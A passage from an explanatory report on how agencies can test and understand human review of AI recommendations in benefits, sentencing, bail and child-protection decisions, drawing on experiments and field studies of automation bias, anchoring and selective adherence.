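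An organisation that tracks only accuracy can also miss a change in how much evidence reviewers need before they say yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence before answering yes than those who worked without AI, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. In a police unit, the same shift would mean more false accusations and fewer missed suspects. People who received only a recommendation were also the fastest, averaging 28.9 seconds against 48.5 seconds for people who explored the evidence without one, which is another reason not to infer accuracy from review time.

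### Planting errors

An agency can't calculate the share of errors that reviewers catch from ordinary records, because nobody knows which of the accepted recommendations were wrong. Planting errors solves this, because the agency knows the right answers in advance. The EDPS describes a version used in X-ray screening, called Threat Image Projection, in which software inserts fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and gives staff immediate feedback. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for organisations that use AI, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. It also advises organisations to document their sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error in a test plan.

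*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing judgement in science that a benefits office could adapt:

1. Take a closed claim and have experts establish the right decision without seeing the software's output.
2. Keep a clean copy, then give the claim a fictional name and change one thing so that the recommendation is wrong.
3. Put the file in the ordinary queue, together with other test files whose recommendations are correct.
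4. Record the reviewer's decision, the documents she opened and the time she took.
5. Stop the file before a letter or payment goes out.

The test needs files with correct recommendations as well as planted errors, because planted errors measure only d, the share of errors reviewers catch, and a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch them all. The final step needs a technical block so that it doesn't depend on someone remembering it. If an agency altered the recommendation on a live claim to test its reviewers, it could end up refusing a real person help with rent.

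Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 30% to 50%. Whether that is precise enough depends on f. In the invented agency, if f is 3%, review helps when the catch rate is above 27%, and the whole interval is above that. If f is 5%, the catch rate has to exceed 45%, which falls inside the interval, so the agency couldn't tell whether its reviewers were helping. This interval is also correct only if the results are independent. It would be wider if a few careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses.

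Measuring f takes more files. If reviewers wrongly override 3 of 100 correct recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%, so the sample is too small to tell whether f is below the 4.4% limit. With 30 wrongful overrides among 1,000 correct recommendations, the range narrows to about 2% to 4%. Comparing groups also takes many files. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors in group A and 15 of 50 in group B, the measured difference is 20 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points.

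When review is tested with planted errors, the kind of error matters as much as the number. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every tool missed were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. He did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. The scores don't measure how well caseworkers catch errors, but a benefits office should plant omissions too, since Ruth's trouble began with a form that had no field for her pay interval.

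Testing can also change the behaviour it measures. The EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so frequent planted errors may make reviewers more alert than usual. That is good for claimants, but the agency would overestimate how well reviewers work without the tests. Planting errors less often reduces this problem but makes the test take longer. An agency can't simply use a catch rate from laboratory research instead. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

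### Blind second review

A second officer can decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's output or the first officer's decision. Unlike files with planted errors, these contain the mistakes that occur in practice, at their real frequency. The agency should draw the sample before decision letters go out, so it can correct any error it finds.

If the two officers disagree, the second may be wrong. Berger and colleagues also examined cases where the AI was wrong and the first person was right. A second person, judging the same case without AI advice, chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. Some cases are hard for both people and software, and an expert with access to further evidence should settle them.

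Agreement can mislead too. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, all eight configurations agreed on a label for 191 questions where the human coders had chosen a different one. Two caseworkers who both rely on Ruth's form could agree on the same wrong income. Leaving disputed files out of the results can also make accuracy look higher than it is, because those files are probably the difficult ones. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all configurations agreed, the accuracy of her main configuration rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed.

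A cheaper variation uses only one officer, who records her own decision before seeing the software's recommendation. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider this order. The agency can then count how often she changed her decision after seeing the recommendation, and check whether the changes were for the better.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

Ruth's income has a correct figure, but there may be no correct answer to whether her circumstances amount to hardship. Experienced social workers can disagree about whether a report of neglect justifies an investigation, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same child under the other decision. An agency could ask a panel of experts to decide the right answer in each case, but the catch rate would then measure agreement with the panel, and the agency should describe it that way.

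In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note that fairness has several definitions, and that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. They compare checklists, which are cheap but may not show whether oversight works, with tests on the people who do the work, which are expensive and may not produce results that apply in other settings. They warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

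Even when a decision requires judgement, part of it usually has a right answer. An agency can test whether reviewers caught a wrong income figure or a missing document, and leave the judgement about hardship out of the catch rate. For the judgement itself, the EDPS recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision. Experts can then check a sample of reviewers' written reasons against those criteria. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with such case reviews, because a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

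Agencies can also test consistency without knowing the right answer. Suppose 200 caseworkers review a fictional neglect report, and half receive a version that differs only in the family's nationality. The software recommends an investigation in both versions. If 62 of 100 caseworkers accept the recommendation for one nationality and 45 of 100 for the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and is good evidence of unequal treatment. The agency still would not know which rate was closer to what the children needed.

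## How AI advice changes a reviewer's judgement

Planting errors in case files shows an agency how many its caseworkers miss, but not why they miss them. A caseworker who never opened Ruth's payslips needs a different remedy from one who read them but still trusted the software. Researchers describe four processes that can distort a reviewer's judgement, and they lead to different mistakes.

*Anchoring* means that a number someone has just seen influences their own estimate. Suppose Ruth's caseworker, reading the file without help, would put the risk of a false claim at 20 out of 100. Instead, she sees the software's score of 81, decides it is too high and settles on 50. Although she disagrees with the score, it has raised her estimate by 30 points. A score that is too low could just as easily make her estimate too low.

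*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes two forms of *automation bias*, in which people either ignore evidence that automated advice is wrong or never look for it. In both cases, they typically follow the wrong advice. Psychologists have documented the bias mainly in aviation and healthcare. They attribute it partly to a belief that machines are superior and partly to reluctance to do demanding mental work.

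*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. A caseworker who suspects that migrants hide income might accept a recommendation to refuse a claimant with a foreign name, but check the payslips when the same recommendation concerns Ruth. The share of errors the caseworker catches overall may look respectable even though most of the errors she misses affect one group.

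Unwarranted distrust, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*, produces the opposite error to automation bias. If the software correctly finds that a claimant is owed a higher allowance and the caseworker rejects the finding because it came from a computer, the claimant loses money. A general warning to be sceptical could reduce automation bias but make algorithm aversion worse.

### Three Dutch experiments

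Much of the early evidence on selective adherence came from US criminal justice. In *Disparate Interactions*, a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen compared laypeople's predictions about defendants with and without an algorithm's risk assessment. Participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that such studies did not compare the algorithm with a human adviser, so people might have treated any expert's number the same way. The studies also gave participants no separate evidence that contradicted the advice, which is needed to test for automation bias.

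In three experiments, participants acted as board members of a fictional Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose between following the score, which meant letting that teacher go, and relying on the written assessments.

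| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the algorithm's score | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the human experts' score | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Odds ratio, algorithm against human (95% interval) | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |
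| Followed the score, Dutch name | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score, Moroccan name | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Odds ratio, Moroccan against Dutch name (95% interval) | – | 1.50 (0.95–2.40) | 0.57 (0.35–0.91) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. (The rows on names include only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.)

In the two studies of citizens, only about one participant in nine followed the score, and it made almost no difference whether they were told it came from an algorithm or a human. This is good evidence against a general habit of obeying computers. But the written assessment was in the same table as the score, so the experiments tested only whether people weigh contrary evidence in front of them, not whether they look for it. A caseworker who would have believed Ruth's payslips may never open them, even though they are two clicks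 away.

The task also had no right answer, so the experiments could measure how often people followed the advice but not how often they should have. If the scores really were 95% accurate, rejecting them in nine cases out of ten may have been unwarranted distrust.

To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan-Dutch surname, El Amrani, in some of the files. In the second study, 12.3% of participants (about 47 of 383) then let her go, compared with 8.6% (about 35 of 409) when she had a Dutch name. The researchers concluded that people follow advice more readily when it matches an ethnic stereotype. The effect is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because few participants let her go in either group and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

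Most of the difference also came from participants who thought the advice was human. Their rate of following it rose from 6.2% for a Dutch name to 12.9% for a Moroccan one, while the rate for the algorithm's advice rose only from 10.6% to 11.6%. Chance could explain the gap between these increases, so the study doesn't show that algorithms weaken the effect. It also gives no sign that they strengthen it, although the researchers had expected them to.

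Ordinary discrimination is another, simpler explanation for the result. El Amrani always had the lowest score, so participants who were inclined to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan name, whatever the advice, would have produced the same figures. A version in which she had a high score would have helped to separate ordinary discrimination from selective adherence. The two are equally bad for the teacher, but they call for different remedies, because better advice would do little about discrimination that does not depend on it.

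The third study took place weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the human experts, and they let the teacher with the Moroccan name go less often than the one with the Dutch name. The stereotype pattern did not appear, but the civil servants still treated two teachers with identical records differently because of their names.

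Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. About a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two sources of advice was not significant (6.9% against 8.8%). But participants may also have given the answers they thought proper, particularly as the survey came through a panel with links to the government. Nobody had run the experiment with civil servants before the scandal, so it's impossible to say how much difference the scandal made or for how long.

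### Choosing between equals

Participants in a US hiring experiment deferred to AI far more. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Each participant completed one scenario without AI, one with neutral recommendations from a simulated AI system, and two in which the system favoured white candidates or candidates from another group. The researchers matched the main candidates on quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and community associations.

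Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the recommendations matched common American stereotypes or contradicted them. This looks more like general deference than selective adherence.

These participants often followed the advice, while the Dutch ones mostly rejected it. The tasks differed in many ways, but the most important difference was probably the other evidence participants had. The Dutch participants had a written assessment that contradicted the score. The Americans were choosing between equally good CVs, so the files gave them no reason to think a recommendation was wrong, and following it didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. The University of Washington's headline, *People mirror AI systems' hiring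 biases, study finds* (2025), is fair for close choices but doesn't describe the Dutch results well.

Many public decisions are close. An official with 50 training places and 200 similar applicants can follow a biased AI ranking without making any decision that looks wrong on its own. Someone who reviewed one successful applicant's file would see a qualified person, and the bias would show only when all the decisions were compared.

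### Weak influence and unequal results

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who make selection decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany.

The researchers asked 528 members of the public to do timed sums and to play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" model left both out. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

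Participants rarely deferred to either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They followed the generic model, which discriminated strongly in favour of men, as often as the fair one. The advice still changed whom they chose. Participants who worked alone slightly favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model participants discriminated against women. Bias by nationality remained even with the fair model, and the generic model pushed choices against Italians.

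Overseers followed AI advice only a little, and to the same extent whether or not the AI had been designed to be fair. The project's own summaries seem to disagree because they report different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes how much overseers followed the advice, and reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) compares the two models, and reports that overseers were just as likely to follow either one.

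Even a slight tendency to follow AI recommendations can skew decisions. Suppose officials with no preference of their own make 10,000 choices between a man and a woman, and software recommends the man in 8,000 of them. If the officials follow 55% of the recommendations for each sex, they choose 4,400 men on the software's advice and another 900 against it. In total, they choose 5,300 men and 4,700 women, even though they reject almost half of the recommendations.

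The professionals favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, but in the fuller analysis these preferences affected their choices equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model. The 2024 summary's statement that participants ignored the advice in line with their discriminatory preferences can therefore be misread as evidence of selective adherence. The fair model may have left nationality bias in place because participants had rated nationality as more important than gender, which they rated least important of all the characteristics, and weak advice is less likely to change a preference that people care about.

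### When a score changes what matters

A risk score can also affect a decision without making anyone misjudge the risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) divides a decision into two stages. An official first estimates a risk, such as the chance that a defendant will not return for trial. She then weighs it against other aims, such as the defendant's liberty. Governments usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how officials weigh it.

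The researchers tested that assumption with 2,140 laypeople, who made simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. The scores made their predictions more accurate. But in the detention task, participants who saw scores reacted more strongly to each increase in the risk they perceived, and this raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loans task, scores made people more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and they granted 8.3% less aid.

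Ruth's caseworker might believe there is a 30% chance that something is wrong with the claim, whether or not the software shows a score. Without a score, the caseworker pays the allowance and asks for another payslip. When a large red number is on the screen, the same 30% seems like a reason to refuse. The caseworker has become stricter, though no legislature decided on a stricter standard. A test with planted errors could miss this change completely, because the caseworker hasn't got any facts wrong.

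Earlier work with judges fits this account but can't confirm it. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. This doesn't settle the question because the assessment could have changed their estimates of risk, how much importance they gave to risk, or both.

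Recent research suggests that a score's value also affects how child protection staff respond to it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that staff disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that staff who could use a score as they saw fit achieved much of the reduction in harm that the tool made possible.

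### Judging before seeing the advice

If an officer records her own decision before she sees the recommendation, the agency can measure review. Recording the decision first is also the most direct remedy for anchoring, because Ruth's caseworker can't move towards a number she hasn't seen and has to look at the evidence before she can write anything.

None of the experiments above compared the two orders, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Judging first also has a drawback, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people whose first judgement the AI contradicted usually rejected its answer even when it was right. An agency that asks staff to judge first should therefore check how much correct advice they reject.

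A large study of recruiters suggests, however, that seeing AI advice first need not make the result less fair if the person then does independent work. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at a Danish recruitment agency whose staff could look at AI recommendations before searching for candidates themselves. Lists from the AI alone were less fair to women and men than lists from recruiters alone, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so differences between the vacancies may explain some of the result. Looking at a list and adding names is also a different task from a caseworker's decision to accept or reject a single refusal.

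In Benk and Miller's word-judging experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took about two-thirds longer than those who saw only a recommendation. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for benefit claims, but even a small increase adds up. If judging each claim before seeing the recommendation added three minutes, 10,000 claims would take an extra 500 hours.

For this order to serve its purpose, the caseworker needs to receive a mixture of claims. An agency might save money by using it only for claims that the software recommends refusing, but she would then know the recommendation before she opened the file. DWP creates such a mixture by adding random low-risk requests to its queue without showing staff the rating.

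### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the results are disappointing. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations other than a statement of the AI's confidence could leave trust unchanged and make joint decisions less accurate.

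In the European Commission experiment, the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, so participants with the generic model could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also told them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate, but participants still followed it as often as the fair model. A reviewer can see from an explanation that gender affected the grade, but she also needs a reason and permission to act on that, and these participants earned more if they picked the strongest performers.

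Explanations can be more useful if they address bias directly. Daish and colleagues asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to fictional prisoners in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. They balanced the recommendations and gave prisoners of different sexes and ethnic groups the same criminal histories, so that any bias in the decisions came from the participants. Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone.

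That comparison changes two things at once, because the people with charts also had balanced advice. The gain over balanced advice without charts was only marginal, and that figure matters to an agency that already has the software. The researchers also generated the bias figures in the charts at random instead of measuring a real model, so the experiment tested how people react to a warning and could not show whether they can use an accurate one to find wrong recommendations.

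*From Text to Trust* (2025) tested language-model analyses as an aid in predicting people's incomes and reoffending. Its baseline was how often people who never saw the AI's advice gave the same wrong answers by coincidence. One form of assistance made participants agree with wrong recommendations less often than this baseline. This is encouraging, provided they did not become equally suspicious of correct ones.

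Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to check. In Ruth's case, "income exceeds the limit by 85%" would meet neither condition. It repeats the software's mistake in plain language, and the caseworker would have to work out the income herself to find the fault. A line such as "two payments found in May, 28 days apart" would take two seconds to read and would show the caseworker where the problem is.

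Confidence scores have a similar weakness. They could help reviewers spend their time on doubtful cases if the software is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. But Ruth's form and her tax records agree, so the software could be highly confident about her case and still be wrong. A caseworker who saw "97% confident" would have one more reason not to check her payslips.

### Reflection, training and awareness of bias

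A system can make reviewers stop and think, for example by requiring them to give one fact that counts against the recommendation before it accepts their decision. Spatola offers indirect support for this approach. In his research, systems that gave people direct answers rather than helping them deliberate were associated with greater reliance over time. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola's account gives no effect sizes, so an agency can't use it to determine how much slower reviews should be. It does suggest that the harm from quick answers may appear months after the time savings.

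A required question can also become routine. If caseworkers learn that the form accepts "no contrary evidence found", they will type it out of habit. Requiring a detail that they can find only in the file, such as the dates of the last two payslips, is more likely to work.

Making people aware of bias has had one measured benefit. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person connects, for example, a racial group with high or low status, and employers often use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues found that taking the test first could make people 13% more likely to select candidates whose race did not match the stereotype for the job. Participants chose candidates just after the test, so the experiment did not measure how long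 the effect lasts. If employers give the training once a year, its effect might fade long before the next session.

In that experiment, neither the participants' earlier experience with hiring or AI nor their measured biases made a difference to their choices. Their opinion of the AI's recommendations did affect their choices, but under some conditions even people who considered the advice poor or unimportant followed its bias, so an agency can't assume that sceptical staff will resist biased advice.

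Training reviewers not to distrust algorithms is also difficult. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, people did not significantly change their decisions in response to an algorithm's prediction, even after they received feedback about its high accuracy or a reward for correct answers. The professionals in the European Commission study asked for such feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override. Both requests are sensible, but the experiment is a reason to test whether feedback changes decisions before relying on it.

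Supervision can make people reject good advice as well as bad. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the answer. Those who knew that a personnel evaluator could see how much they relied on AI relied on it less. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers had accepted. If a manager announces that he will monitor rubber-stamping, caseworkers could similarly override a few recommendations to look independent. That would raise the override rate without helping anyone affected by a wrong recommendation.

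### From an online task to an official's desk

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and used people who would never meet the teacher, defendant or applicant, but there are good reasons to take them seriously. Green and Chen note that judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as laypeople, and that some biases in financial decisions are stronger among professionals. They also report that the results of earlier experiments with laypeople closely matched the behaviour of real judges. Such experiments are also inexpensive and can reveal a problem before an AI system affects anyone.

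But professional experience could change the results in either direction. A caseworker who has handled hundreds of four-weekly claims may recognise Ruth's double payday immediately, and no online volunteer will. Experience can also lead people to trust software too much, or to reject software that deserves their trust. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. He called the danger "falling asleep at the wheel".

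The short tasks also leave out the repetition that makes up most of an official's work. An official has little reason to trust a tool she has never used, but good reason once it has been right 400 times in a row, which is when a wrong recommendation is hardest to catch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that deference could grow as officials gain experience with reliable systems, so their finding of no general automation bias applies best to people who are new to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments that follow people over many encounters with an algorithm.

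A simulation also cannot reproduce the consequences of real decisions. No participant had a manager who disliked overrides, sixty more files in the queue, or a claimant on the phone. Depending on the office, these pressures could make an official more or less careful than a volunteer. An agency can learn something about its own staff by giving them equally difficult test files in their first week with the software and again after six months. If they catch 60% of the wrong recommendations in the first test but only 35% in the second, the first result was a poor guide to the review that claimants now receive.

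## What officials do with AI advice at work

In a few places, nearly all in the United States, researchers have studied what judges and child protection staff do with algorithmic advice in real cases. The results conflict. Risk scores changed some judges' decisions in Wisconsin and Virginia but brought no measurable benefit. Child protection staff in Pennsylvania and Colorado noticed things the software had missed.

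Most of these tools are simple formulas that add up points for facts such as earlier convictions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Officials may well treat a summary written by a language model differently from a point score.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

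Court records show when a judge released a defendant who then missed court, but not when she jailed someone who would have turned up. Researchers therefore can't simply count a court's wrong decisions with and without an AI tool.

Random assignment partly solves this problem, because it lets researchers measure whether a tool reduces errors without knowing how many errors there are. Suppose a judge sees a recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen hearings and not in another 1,000. About the same number of defendants in each group would behave if she released them without bail. Nobody knows the true number, but suppose it is 700. If the judge releases 620 of these people with the tool and 600 without it, she has needlessly set bail for 80 people in the first group and 100 in the second. If the true number were 750, both totals would rise by 50, but the difference would still be 20.

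### Judges and risk scores

Researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or for a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares hearings in which the judge saw the recommendation with hearings in which the judge did not.

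| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 948 | 943 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 232 (24.5%) | 284 (30.1%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended it | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 149 of 344 (43.3%) |
| Cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | 89 of 599 (14.9%) |
| Cash bail overall | 243 (25.6%) | 238 (25.2%) |

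The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings where it was on view, which sounds like a great deal of influence. But it also matched in 69.9% of the hearings where the judge never saw it. Seeing the advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2.0), and the total amount of cash bail hardly moved. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say judges followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but the trial's counts show that this is the rate for hearings without it.)

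The judge's error rate did not change either, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi this held across race and gender. Obeying the PSA in every case would have produced significantly more errors about missed court dates and violent crime, and the PSA tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have behaved without it. The judge was therefore right to reject much of the advice, but seeing it brought no measurable benefit. This is good evidence about a narrow question. The data were interim, and *Better Together?* points out that Imai and colleagues' 2023 analysis, the first of the trial, evaluated only one judge.

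In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing, which the legislature hoped would keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The evidence covers judges across the state, but use of the assessment was not randomly assigned. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac, found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. However, the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

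Part of the reason is that judges' departures from the recommendations followed patterns. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, employment and marital status all predicted departures towards leniency. Some of this could be deliberate. A judge might think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old man even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend, and a tool that predicts only reoffending does not assess blame. Race also predicted departures, and Black defendants received longer sentences, which is much harder to defend as serving an aim other than preventing reoffending.

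Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep people out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because of warning signs that the tool didn't record, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation estimates.

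Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, according to the 2019 paper. This goes against the worry that officials defer more to a tool as it becomes familiar, but sentencing scores are often wrong, so judges regularly have reason to doubt them.

An average across judges can hide large differences in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. A few judges beat the algorithm, and the researchers examined the case files to find out how. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail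 people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had information that the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges used the relevant parts. The sample had 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and the explanation is suggestive at best.

### Recommendations that shift the blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, which usually come together. It uses a June 2011 change in Kentucky law. Judges there had seen each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) for years without a recommendation about how to use it. The new law recommended that they set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the calculation of risk stayed the same.

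*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that in the months before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those. Such releases rose by about 50% afterwards, which would take them from 32% to roughly 48%.

Only part of that increase came from the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, she attributed a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors, about whom judges would have learned little from a "low risk" label. Lenient decisions for this group also rose, by about 15 percentage points.

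Albright argues that release recommendations change judges' decisions, even without giving them new information, by reducing the blame they face. The public sees the mistake when a judge releases someone who commits a crime, but not when a judge detains someone needlessly. If the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame for a bad outcome.

A simplified version of her model makes the logic clear. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct, *C* the cost to the judge if a release goes wrong and *D* the cost of detaining someone. The judge sets money bail when the expected cost of release is higher:

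**pC > D, or p > D/C**

If C is five times D, she sets bail for anyone whose risk is above 20%. If the recommendation reduces C to four times D, the cut-off rises to 25%, and defendants whose risk is between 20% and 25% go home without paying, although nobody's estimate of their risk has changed.

The results fit this account, but some judges may have released more people because they thought they should respect a statute, whether or not they feared criticism. Either way, the wording of the advice had an effect that better prediction can't explain. The same effect may have occurred in reverse at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, in which the agency's release rates fell by 50% after it removed release recommendations from its software. But the software's predictions changed at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two causes.

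A visible mistake can do a judge more harm close to an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their earlier behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial barely changed. The temporary rise in agreement doesn't by itself show that judges had learned to trust the algorithm.

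The greater leniency in Kentucky did not reach everyone equally. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 version of Albright's work in which the racial gap in incarceration grew after the reform. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise reports a wider racial gap in pretrial release. The gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and because the same judge was more likely to override them for Black defendants than for white defendants. The difference between counties would widen the statewide gap even if every judge were even-handed, so reviewing one courtroom at a time would not reveal it.

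An earlier brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration. This need not contradict Albright, who measured bail decisions rather than time in jail. A defendant who could afford bail would have gone home even before the reform.

### When child protection staff correct the tool

Since August 2016, call workers in Allegheny County have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of suspected abuse or neglect. If the predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the screen also labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker can decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

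For a time, a fault made the software read some entries in families' records as zero, so staff saw incorrect scores. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. The fault worked like a test with planted errors, except that it was accidental and involved real families and staff who did not know that anyone would check.

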